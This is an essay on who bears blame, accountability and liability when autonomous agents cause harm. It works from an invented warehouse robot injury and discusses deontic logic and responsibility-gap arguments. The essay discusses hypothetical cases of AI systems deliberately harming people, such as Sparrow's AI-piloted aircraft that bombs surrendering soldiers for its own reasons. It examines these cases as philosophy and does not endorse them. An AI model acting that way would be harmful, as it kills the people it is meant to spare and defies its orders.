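# Assigning Responsibility for Harm Done by Autonomous Agents

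## What it takes to hold someone responsible under a set of rules

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that selects its own actions toward a goal, without a person choosing each one. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software that trades shares on its own. When one of them does damage, it can be hard to say who should be held responsible, because nobody chose the harmful act and several people usually helped make it possible. Philosophers mostly ask whether anyone deserves blame for the damage, while lawyers ask who has to pay for it. Logicians and computer scientists try to define responsibility precisely enough for a program to work out who bears it. Solving one of these problems doesn't necessarily solve the others.

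An invented accident shows how they can differ. A firm (the deployer) uses robots in its warehouse to carry shelving to the packing tables, and each robot picks its own route. The company that made the robots (the developer) skipped its test of how a robot reacts to a person crouching in an aisle. The deployer has a supervisor on duty to watch the floor, with a stop button within reach. While the supervisor is not watching, a worker crouches in an aisle to pick up a dropped box, and a robot turns into the aisle and breaks the worker's leg. The test would have exposed the fault, and a supervisor who was watching could have pressed the button in time.

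### What "responsible" can mean

Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought the outcome about or contributed to it, whether or not blame is due. A gust of wind, for example, can be causally responsible for a broken window. The robot is causally responsible for the harm, and so is the firm, which chose to run robots in aisles where people work. The maker and the supervisor are too, if omissions count as contributions.

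Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, count a person as blameworthy for something when it is appropriate to blame that person for it, even if nobody does. The supervisor would be just as blameworthy if the injured worker decided to let the matter drop.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, describe it as a relation between an agent and a "forum" that supervises the agent, asks questions and judges the answers. The forum need not be the party that assigned the task. For example, a firm may give a supervisor the job of watching, but a government safety inspector may ask the supervisor about it afterwards.

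A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Van de Poel and Sand imagine that you suddenly slap someone during a conversation. That person may fairly demand to know why, even if the reason is that you have a condition that causes seizures. They argue that the demand is fair as long as there is a reasonable suspicion that you had control. The inspector can likewise demand an explanation from the supervisor on the day of the accident, though the supervisor may turn out to have a good one.

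Liability is a duty to bear the consequences of harm, for instance by paying damages. Legal liability depends on the law in force, and some of it is strict, meaning that the injured person does not have to prove fault. Moral liability is more contested. Van de Poel and Sand report that H. L. A. Hart tied it to blame, while Tony Honoré thought that having caused the harm can sometimes be enough. Their slapping case favours Honoré, at least a little. If the slap does real injury, it seems right that you should help and call a doctor once the seizure has passed, although you could not have prevented the slap. This kind of liability requires control over how you respond to the injury, but not over the slap that caused it.

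So far, this section has dealt with responsibility for things that have already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "What is a person responsible for?" can also be a question about someone's duties, as when a parent is responsible for a child. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand define it as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs holds, judged before anyone knows whether it will. Following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, they say this involves making sure that some process will bring the result about, checking now and then that the process still works, and stepping in when it does not.

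The supervisor had a forward-looking responsibility for the safety of the floor from the start of the shift. On Goodin's account, a supervisor who dozes through the afternoon fails in this responsibility even if nobody is hurt, while one who watches closely and presses the button fulfils it even if the button jams and the worker ends up in hospital.

### What a normative system contains

Both kinds of responsibility require a set of rules. A normative system is a set of norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions) together with rules for what happens when someone breaks one. Criminal codes and warehouse safety manuals are both examples.

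Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, insist that norms are soft constraints, which agents can break. For a long time, computer scientists instead wrote specifications that ruled out illegal behaviour, which left them no basis for dealing with it when it occurred anyway.

The same authors borrow a classification of norms from the sociologist Göran Therborn that fits the warehouse well. Regulative norms describe what each party should contribute, such as the supervisor's duty to watch the floor while the robots are running. Distributive norms allocate costs and risks, such as by making the firm pay for injuries at work. Constitutive norms define the system of action and who belongs to it. In logic they usually take the form "X counts as Y". *Deontic Logic* (Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of cars counting as vehicles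 for an institution concerned with traffic. In the warehouse, a person whose name is on the rota counts as the supervisor. This rule matters when two people each say the other was on duty.

Designers can make some breaches impossible in advance. Engineers call this regimentation, as opposed to enforcement, which means detecting breaches and punishing them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that where a norm concerns a physical state, designers can block a forbidden command but cannot guarantee the state. For example, the maker could program the robot to refuse any speed above walking pace, but this would not guarantee that no one in the warehouse ever gets hurt.

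After a harm, whoever applies the rules has to find the breach, identify the party that committed it and decide the consequence. The maker skipped a test on its own list, but that is a breach only if a contract, a statute or some other norm makes the list binding. Identifying the party means connecting the breach to someone with a duty, which is easier for the supervisor than for the maker, whose duties may have been to the firm and not to the worker. The consequence is often a new duty, such as a duty to compensate, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only when someone has broken another duty. The new duty can also fall on a third party. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) discusses a case in which one agent fails to do as told and a different agent acquires the duty to impose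 a sanction.

### Obligation in symbols

Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The philosopher G. H. von Wright turned it into a full branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Its basic operators attach to a whole sentence. If p stands for "the floor has a supervisor watching it", then:

- O p means that p is obligatory.
- P p means that p is permitted.
- F p means that p is forbidden.

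With ¬ for "not", one operator is enough to define the rest. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory, so F p is short for O¬p. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, so P p is short for ¬O¬p. One can also start from permission and say that something is obligatory when leaving it undone is not permitted, so O p is short for ¬P¬p.

Logicians use possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, to define when such formulas are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the standard version. Some worlds are acceptable, or ideal, relative to ours, meaning that everything obligatory in our world holds in them. Then p is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permitted if it is true in at least one and forbidden if it is true in none. The actual world need not be among them, so the logic allows for wrongdoing.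 "p is obligatory" does not imply "p", whereas "p is necessary", in the ordinary sense of necessity, does.

The standard system also assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world, so p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory, since both would then have to hold in that world. But real rules can conflict. The firm's manual might require the supervisor to watch the floor at all times and also to answer the office telephone. Broersen and colleagues consider the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because they excluded such conflicts, and later logicians have developed ways to allow for them.

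Real rules also may not cover every case. The standard system classes everything as obligatory, forbidden or optional, even if the legislator never considered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one remedy, which is to add an operator meaning "according to the normative system". Suppose the manual has no entry on running robots during a fire drill. Then the statement "according to the manual, this is obligatory" is false, and so are the corresponding statements with "forbidden" and "optional".

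### Why the formulas need names in them

Let h stand for "the worker gets hurt". Any sensible set of warehouse rules makes O¬h true, meaning that it ought to be that the worker does not get hurt. The robot broke the worker's leg, so h is true and the actual world is not acceptable under the rules. But O¬h does not identify who is responsible, because it names no one and would be the same if the supervisor had been watching or the maker had run the test.

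Logicians add operators for agents so that obligations can be about what a particular party does. For example, [s]h means "the supervisor sees to it that h". With these operators, the position of the word "not" matters a great deal.

| Formula | Meaning | After the accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O¬h | It ought to be that the worker does not get hurt | Broken, but by no one in particular |
| O¬[s]h | The supervisor ought not to bring it about that the worker gets hurt | Kept, if merely failing to watch is not bringing the injury about |
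| O[s]¬h | The supervisor ought to see to it that the worker does not get hurt | Broken by the supervisor |

The middle formula gives a supervisor only the duty any passer-by has, which is not to injure people. A supervisor's job carries the stronger duty in the last row.

That last formula is stricter than Goodin's notion of seeing to something, though both use the same words. On nearly all logical accounts, if an agent sees to it that p, then p is true. If a watchful supervisor's stop button jams and the worker is hurt, the supervisor has not, in the logician's sense, seen to it that the worker stays unhurt, and so has broken O[s]¬h. On Goodin's account, the supervisor did everything the responsibility required. For assigning blame, Goodin's reading seems better, or else the formula needs added conditions about what the supervisor could do and know.

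The philosopher John Horty raises a further difficulty for the possible-worlds reading. Suppose a gambler can keep $5 or stake it, and staking it will either win another $5 or lose the original $5. The best worlds are those in which the gambler wins, and the gambler gambles in all of them. The reading therefore implies that the gambler ought to gamble, which is poor advice. In the warehouse case, the firm saves the supervisor's wages in the best worlds and nobody gets hurt, so the reading implies that the firm ought to do without the supervisor. Horty instead derives what an agent ought to do by comparing the available actions, allowing for everything that might happen after each. His critics reply that the problem may lie in the standard reading of O, or that it has little to do with agency.

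### Control and knowledge

A person who breaks an obligation is not necessarily to blame. Philosophers usually also require that the person had enough control over the action and was suitably aware of what was going on (*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018).

Van de Poel and Sand follow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on how much control responsibility requires. The action must come from a process in the person that is sensitive to reasons. If someone else might also have produced the same result, the result must depend in the right way on what the person did. The person need not have been able to act otherwise. A supervisor who was reading the news would meet the condition about the action, but one who had fainted would not.

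The test about the result is problematic when several people contribute. In a case from Gunnar Björnsson, three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake, and two portions are enough to poison it. None of the three could have saved the lake alone, so Fischer and Ravizza's test seems to clear all three of responsibility. Van de Poel and Sand think this is wrong and suggest a weaker test that requires only that the person's act would make the difference in some possible scenario, though they concede that this may be too weak.

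The knowledge condition has several parts. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. At first sight, John is blameworthy only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might result and at least one alternative. If he mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, although most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse when it is the person's own fault.

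That qualification bears on the maker, which skipped the test and so did not know that its robots would run into a crouching person. Holly Smith calls such an omission a "benighting act", one that leaves a person unaware that what they later do is wrong. If blame for skipping the test also requires awareness at the time that skipping it was wrong, and the maker lacked that awareness, then its blame must depend on some still earlier act. Michael Zimmerman has built an argument on this regress that, if it succeeds, would undermine much ordinary blame.

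Whether someone is responsible also depends on how demanding a version of the two conditions one picks. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes a culpability version, which requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, from a negligence version, which requires only having caused the damage and having been able to foresee it. If the maker's staff honestly believed the robots were safe, the maker is not responsible under the culpability version but probably is under the negligence version, since the test was meant to reveal foreseeable accidents.

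### Responsible according to which rules?

In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Aldo Iván Ramírez Abarca and Jan Broersen (2022) define responsibility as a relation between an agent and some circumstances by which the agent can be blamed or praised for its "measure of involvement in the obtaining of those circumstances", "all in the context ...". They judge involvement by whether the agent brought about what happened, whether it acted knowingly, and whether it acted intentionally. What the agent ought to have done then determines whether that involvement earns blame, praise or neither.

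Whether someone is responsible under a set of rules depends on what those rules require, as well as on what happened. In *Responsibility of AI Systems*, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) describe a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and could have avoided her by running off the road. They ask whether a traffic law that forbids running off the road at that spot excuses the car. The law doesn't change whether the car could physically have done so or whether that would have spared the pedestrian. Similarly, if the warehouse manual didn't include the duty to watch, the worker's leg would still be broken, but the supervisor's inattention would not breach the manual.

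A verdict of responsibility can be no better than the rules behind it. A firm that writes its own manual can attribute every breach on the warehouse floor to the supervisor. The supervisor is then responsible under the manual, and this may be true even if the firm gave one person forty robots to watch. Whether the supervisor deserves the blame is a question for morality, a different normative system, where it matters whether anyone could have watched forty robots at once.

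## The view that no one can fairly be blamed

In the warehouse accident, the maker skipped a test and the supervisor was not watching. The case for saying that nobody deserves blame is easier to see without these mistakes. Suppose the robot passed the test, and the supervisor was watching and pressed the button as fast as anyone could. But the robot keeps learning while it works. Over several weeks it has met many empty cartons on the floor and learned to save time by pushing low objects aside, and it now treats a crouching worker the same way. A person who pushed a heavy trolley into the worker would deserve blame, but it is hard to name anyone who deserves it in this case.

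Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame for it but no one meets the conditions for blame. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under leading theories and how much people strongly intuit should be assigned. If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because no one reasonably expects to find a culprit. Da Silva thinks well of Johannes Himmelreich's test, which says there is a gap when a very simple agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been.

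### Machines that learn on the job

The worry about learning machines goes back to Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, and in this way passes control from the maker to the operator. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines upset this arrangement, because no manual can list what they will do. With numbers added, the argument runs:

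1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it. This means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can, even in principle, predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do do not have enough control over it.
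4. So neither the maker nor the operator is fairly responsible for what the machine does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. So there will be harms for which no one is fairly responsible.

Matthias focuses mainly on the second premise. In conventional programming, a person writes every line and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to infer its behaviour by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, also removes the boundary between training and use. The system must try things that may not work in order to improve, so its designer has to permit errors.

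One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but that proof doesn't show how long this executive would have to wait that morning. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

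Adding a human supervisor would not always restore control. Matthias mentions a program for diagnosing lung cancer that is useful in rural areas because no pathologist is there to check it. And no person could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability does not require control, so his argument is better read as being about blame. It also does not depend entirely on machines that learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people also struggle to predict systems that are merely complex or opaque, and that large bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before learning machines did. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which puts more weight on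 corporate power than his original argument did.

### A war crime without a criminal

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has made no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human pilot who acted for the same reason would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and concludes that none of them can fairly be blamed.

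The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they told the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

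The commanding officer is a more promising candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this precedent covers the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He argues that a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

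The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold it responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires it to suffer in a way that would move us. If we punished the wrong machine by mistake, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers, since we should care about its death as we do about theirs.

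Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. He also holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that sending these weapons into battle would be wrong.

The step about the commander is the weakest. If autonomy means only that the weapon is hard to predict, the artillery precedent still applies. Sparrow says it also means that the weapon *could* attack a different target, but he concedes that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". His comparison with children does not settle the matter either, because an officer who sends children into battle deserves blame for sending them, even if not for each killing they commit.

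### Wanting someone to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher distinguishes two things people want after a harm, compensation and punishment. Insurance funds, strict liability and vicarious liability (making one party pay for what another did) could compensate people injured by robots. Punishment is harder to arrange, because retributivists believe people should suffer only in proportion to what they deserve.

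Danaher argues that people who see a harm look for a culprit to punish, and that robots will cause more harm as they take over more work, even if each robot is safer than a human worker. The robots will not deserve punishment. Often their makers will not either, because on his account retributive blame requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a large team built the robot, any remaining blame may be spread thinly among its members. He concludes that people will want to punish someone but will find nobody who deserves it.

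A strict retributivist can reply that this is no failure of justice, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he worries that people may respond to it by picking a scapegoat or losing trust in courts that punish no one. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who want criminal justice to focus on reducing harm. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* questions the link he draws between the common wish to punish and the theories that justify punishment.

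One remedy would be to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Managers would know the rule before they entered the business, which would make punishing them fairer. But Danaher points out that such a rule can still punish people who do not deserve it. The Japanese commander Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

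### Whom people blame

Danaher's claim that people want retribution draws on research into how people punish one another, and it may not fully apply to machines. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports that people who believe more strongly in free will have harsher attitudes to wrongdoing, apparently because they hold wrongdoers more responsible. Someone who doubts that a robot freely chooses anything may feel less need to punish it, though their desire to punish someone for the harm may be just as strong.

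Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most of them, the car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some, the main driver was on a safe course and the second wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. Participants rated how much each party was to blame and how much it had caused the death. The researchers combined these two ratings, and also combined the car's ratings with those of its manufacturer. Their main analyses cover 786 people in the first study and, for cars shared between a human and a machine, 382 in the second and 586 in the third.

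When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, and the amount did not differ significantly between humans and machines. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study and at least 13 in the second. The presence of a human seems to have lowered the machine's share. In the second study, a fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian received a blame score of 75.6, but a machine that made the same mistake with a human as its backup received 59.5. Beliefs about competence did not explain the difference, since participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. The effect disappeared in the third study, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

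These results suggest that in the original warehouse accident, where both the robot and the supervisor failed, the supervisor's presence would reduce the blame on the robot and its maker. They also lend some support to the fear of scapegoating, because participants gave a little blame even to people riding in fully autonomous cars, who had no part in the driving. But some driver made a mistake in every story, so the experiments do not show how people respond when nobody makes one.

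Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, came closer to the philosophers' case by turning Sparrow's example into an experiment. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Each participant read one version of the story, in which the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. After exclusions, 307 participants remained, with 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. On a seven-point scale, they judged the bombing about equally wrong whichever pilot carried it out, and the countries differed only very slightly.

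So people do not seem to treat the machine's act as a mere accident, and Danaher's argument depends on their not doing so. But people can call an act wrong without wanting to punish anyone for it, and Kneer and Christen describe the earlier research on blaming machines as mixed. In some studies people judged AI systems less harshly than humans who did the same thing, while in others they blamed the systems as much or more. If people are ready to blame machines, there is a different danger, which is that humans who deserve blame might escape it.

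### Four gaps instead of one

The problem so far has been that there is no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this the culpability gap and distinguish it from three other gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | An avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to those affected | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
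| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's system to support its decisions |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI |

Even if someone could be found who deserved blame for each harm, the other three gaps could remain. Blaming a doctor for relying on an opaque program does not help the doctor explain the diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite cases in which private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. Similarly, punishing an official would not give the claimants that explanation.

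Active responsibility is more closely tied to blame, because people who expect to be blamed have a stronger incentive to prevent harm. But incentives would not always be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes that a product's effects on users' privacy are none of the company's business, and soldiers who know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully.

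Closing one of the other gaps may likewise leave the gap in blame open. Da Silva notes that a rule requiring AI systems to be explainable might help citizens understand official decisions but still leave nobody culpable for a bad one. He takes this as a reason not to use one name for all four gaps, since they have different causes and may need different remedies.

### Knowing that something may go wrong

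The weakest premise in Matthias's argument is the third, that people who cannot predict what a machine will do lack the control that blame requires. A driver who speeds past a school does not know whether a child will run into the road, but still deserves blame, because knowing that one might is reason enough to slow down. Similarly, a maker cannot tell which of its robots will pick up a dangerous habit or when, but it may well know that robots that keep learning around people sometimes do. It can then limit their speed, stop them from changing how they respond to obstacles, or test them again every month.

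Matthias touches on this in his footnotes. He allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual does not properly warn of their dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". That blame is different from blame for the executive's wait, but it may matter most. He also accepts that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, though he dismisses such predictions because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But we can blame the speeding driver without a guarantee of harm, and a known failure rate should affect whether a company sells a machine at all.

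In his 2016 paper, Danaher says he thinks it would be unfair to call someone reckless merely for building a highly autonomous machine that might do harm, since we do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way. That seems right, but it does not excuse a maker who knew of a particular danger and ignored it.

How far this shrinks the gap depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Every maker knows that a robot might hurt someone. If that were enough for blame, the requirement of foresight would never excuse anyone. It is much harder to foresee that a robot will learn to push cartons aside and then meet a crouching worker. A reasonable standard for blame would require that the maker could have foreseen more than a general risk of injury, but not the exact sequence of events. If the maker in the altered warehouse case took every precaution that this standard requires, there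 is still nobody to blame for the broken leg.

Someone may also be to blame, but not enough to match the harm. An officer who deploys a weapon with a known chance of attacking the wrong people takes a risk, perhaps a terrible one, whereas a pilot who deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers commits a massacre. The officer may deserve blame, but much less than the pilot, so on Da Silva's definition a gap remains. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist because they think a developer or user is always at fault. But risking a harm can be less blameworthy than choosing it, so it is harder to show that the developer or user deserves the full amount of blame.

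### Gaps worth having

Even if some gaps are real, they may not all need filling. Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. They think society can accept such failures as long as it keeps the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because the hard question is what reasonable care with AI would involve.

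Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are good to have. He is thinking of tragic choices, in which a person cannot fulfil one moral obligation without sacrificing another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong somebody, or at least feel that way, whatever the decision. People can pretend that there is no conflict, pass the decision to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Danaher finds drawbacks in all three. Taking responsibility, for instance, develops moral character, but it also invites others to blame and punish people for choices that had no good answer.

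Passing the decision to another person only shifts the burden to them. Danaher gives the example of Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users do not have to. Present machines, at least, can make the decision without suffering over it. But people get the full benefit only if they accept a responsibility gap and do not insist on finding a human to blame for the result.

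The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for how they divided the budget between treatments, they are still responsible when they have a machine divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the resulting choice leaves someone wronged. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field have acted sensibly, whatever the arbitrator decides. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for how a tragic choice turns out, even when a human makes it.

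This last reply is the most persuasive, but it also makes the machine less important. If the doctor with one ventilator does not deserve blame, giving the decision to a program does not remove any deserved blame. It may only make people less inclined to blame someone unfairly. The argument also covers fewer cases than its title might suggest. The warehouse robot case involved no conflict between two obligations, so it gives no reason to welcome a gap.

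Companies could still abuse the idea by describing ordinary cost-cutting as a tragic choice and blaming a machine for the results. Danaher therefore wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether delegating it is worth the loss of human control. He also says they should delegate only when confident that the system is reliable. A hospital that lets an untested program allocate its ventilators can still deserve blame for doing so, even if no one deserves blame for which patient goes without one.

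## The view that some human is always responsible

Many philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps, cases where a harm calls for blame but nobody is fit to receive it. When a robot breaks someone's leg, they argue, either a person was at fault for how it was built or used, or the injury was an ordinary accident. Because they allow for accidents, few of them believe that someone deserves blame for every harm.

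### Partners and instruments

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents, but denies that they act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage them. He sees the human and the machine as collaborators, with the human in charge. He compares them to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult stands by to give new orders. Nyholm argues that a person who sits in a self-driving car ready to take over is likewise responsible for how it drives. He holds the manufacturer responsible if it monitors the car and keeps updating the software to suit its own preferences.

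One difficulty is that doing something together normally takes a shared intention. Two friends out for a walk, unlike two strangers on the same pavement, each intend that they walk together. A car can take its passenger home without intending that they travel together.

It may be simpler to treat the machine as an instrument, even if it is also an agent. Horses and police dogs are agents that cannot be blamed, and people have long used them as instruments. A police dog's trainer has to train it well and warn its handlers of the dangers, and the handlers have to keep it away from bystanders. If the dog bites a child because one of them neglected these duties, people hold that person responsible, even though the dog acted on its own. Robot makers and their customers have similar duties, which are probably stricter because a maker has more control over how a robot turns out than a breeder has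 over a dog.

Both comparisons work best when the person in charge has done something wrong. The adult wanted the bank robbed, and the handler was careless. In the version of the warehouse accident where everyone took care, the firm only wanted its shelving moved. If we call the robot the firm's instrument, we know whose conduct to examine, but we still have to ask whether that conduct was wrong.

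### Taking the risk

The central argument against the gap is about risk. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, describe how Johannes Himmelreich applies it to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. The commander may have no control over a particular harm that the weapon does, but does control the risk of such harm, and Himmelreich thinks this is enough for responsibility. Applied to makers and deployers in general, the argument runs:

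1. The people who build or deploy a learning machine know that they cannot predict everything it will do.
2. They decide whether to release it, where, and with what safeguards.
3. Someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's safety is reckless. Someone who overlooks such a risk, but should have noticed it, is negligent. Both deserve blame if harm results.
4. So if releasing the machine was an unjustified risk, someone deserves blame for the harm.
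5. If the risk was justified, the harm was an accident, and there is no reason to expect a culprit.
6. Either way, there is no gap.

Matthias starts from the same unpredictability and treats it as an excuse. Here it is part of what makes the release blameworthy.

How much unpredictability matters depends on the harm the machine might do. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, but they cannot hurt anyone. It would be reckless to deploy an armed robot that was equally hard to predict. Most machines on sale fall in between, because their makers test them until they behave reliably but cannot rule out a small chance of harm.

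Whether it is right to take that chance depends partly on scale. Suppose a self-driving car injures someone on one trip in ten million. A passenger who takes one trip is not reckless, but a company that runs a hundred million trips a year should expect about ten injuries and needs to justify them, perhaps on the grounds that human drivers would have injured more people.

In the careful version of the warehouse accident, the question is whether the robots needed to keep learning around people. If robots with fixed behaviour would have done the job nearly as well, a maker that knew of the danger took a needless risk and deserves blame, even though nobody could have foreseen what happened with the cartons.

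A defender of the responsibility gap should reject step 5. The injury looks like a gap by Himmelreich's own test, since a human who shoved a trolley into the worker would have been responsible. Calling the injury an accident assumes that the robot's act is more like a brake failing than like a shove. That seems right for a robot that cannot tell a person from a carton, but it is less obvious for Sparrow's imaginary aircraft, which has a reason for bombing surrendering soldiers.

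### Blame for the risk and blame for the death

The main objection to this argument is that the blame it identifies is for the wrong thing, or is too little. Suppose two firms skip the same safety test. One firm's robot kills somebody, while the other's, by luck, harms nobody. Both firms took the same risk, so their engineers seem equally blameworthy, and none of that blame seems to be for the death.

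The blame may also be far too small for the harm. Da Silva quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit on a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual seriously enough at fault to receive what might seem a fitting penalty. Many people were each a little to blame, but their combined blame did not seem to match the disaster.

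The usual reply appeals to moral luck, the idea that how much blame people deserve can depend on things outside their control. Most of us blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, even if the only difference is that a child happened to be on the road. If we are right, the engineers at the unlucky firm deserve blame for the death itself, and more blame than the engineers at the other firm.

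Many philosophers reject moral luck because they think it unfair to blame people more for something they could not control. But rejecting it weakens the objection, because if luck makes no difference to blame, the death called for no more blame than the risk did. People may still feel that someone should answer for the death in particular, but they would be mistaken. So at least part of the shortfall disappears whichever side is right about luck.

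The reply works less well for disasters like the ferry. It seems harsh to blame nearly two hundred deaths on a sailor who forgot one routine check, however bad the luck. Luck also cannot turn recklessness into intent, so the officer who deploys Sparrow's aircraft still deserves less blame than a human pilot would for the same massacre. But it is not clear that the massacre calls for as much blame as the pilot would deserve. If the aircraft is incapable of guilt, nobody has committed the pilot's crime, and the comparison with the pilot may mislead us.

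### What would be bad about a gap?

Da Silva reports that Peter Königs traces harms involving AI to the recklessness or malice of developers and users. Königs also argues that even if autonomous robots do create responsibility gaps, we need not regard them as a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about the words, but this does not answer Königs, because we could stop saying "gap" and still ask what is so bad about a harm for which nobody deserves blame.

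One concern about a responsibility gap is that victims may get no explanation, apology or compensation, though compensation, at least, does not require blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise writers who dismiss the gap as a false problem, a view they call "deflationism". Their case is strongest for gaps that have little to do with blame, such as a doctor's inability to explain a diagnosis.

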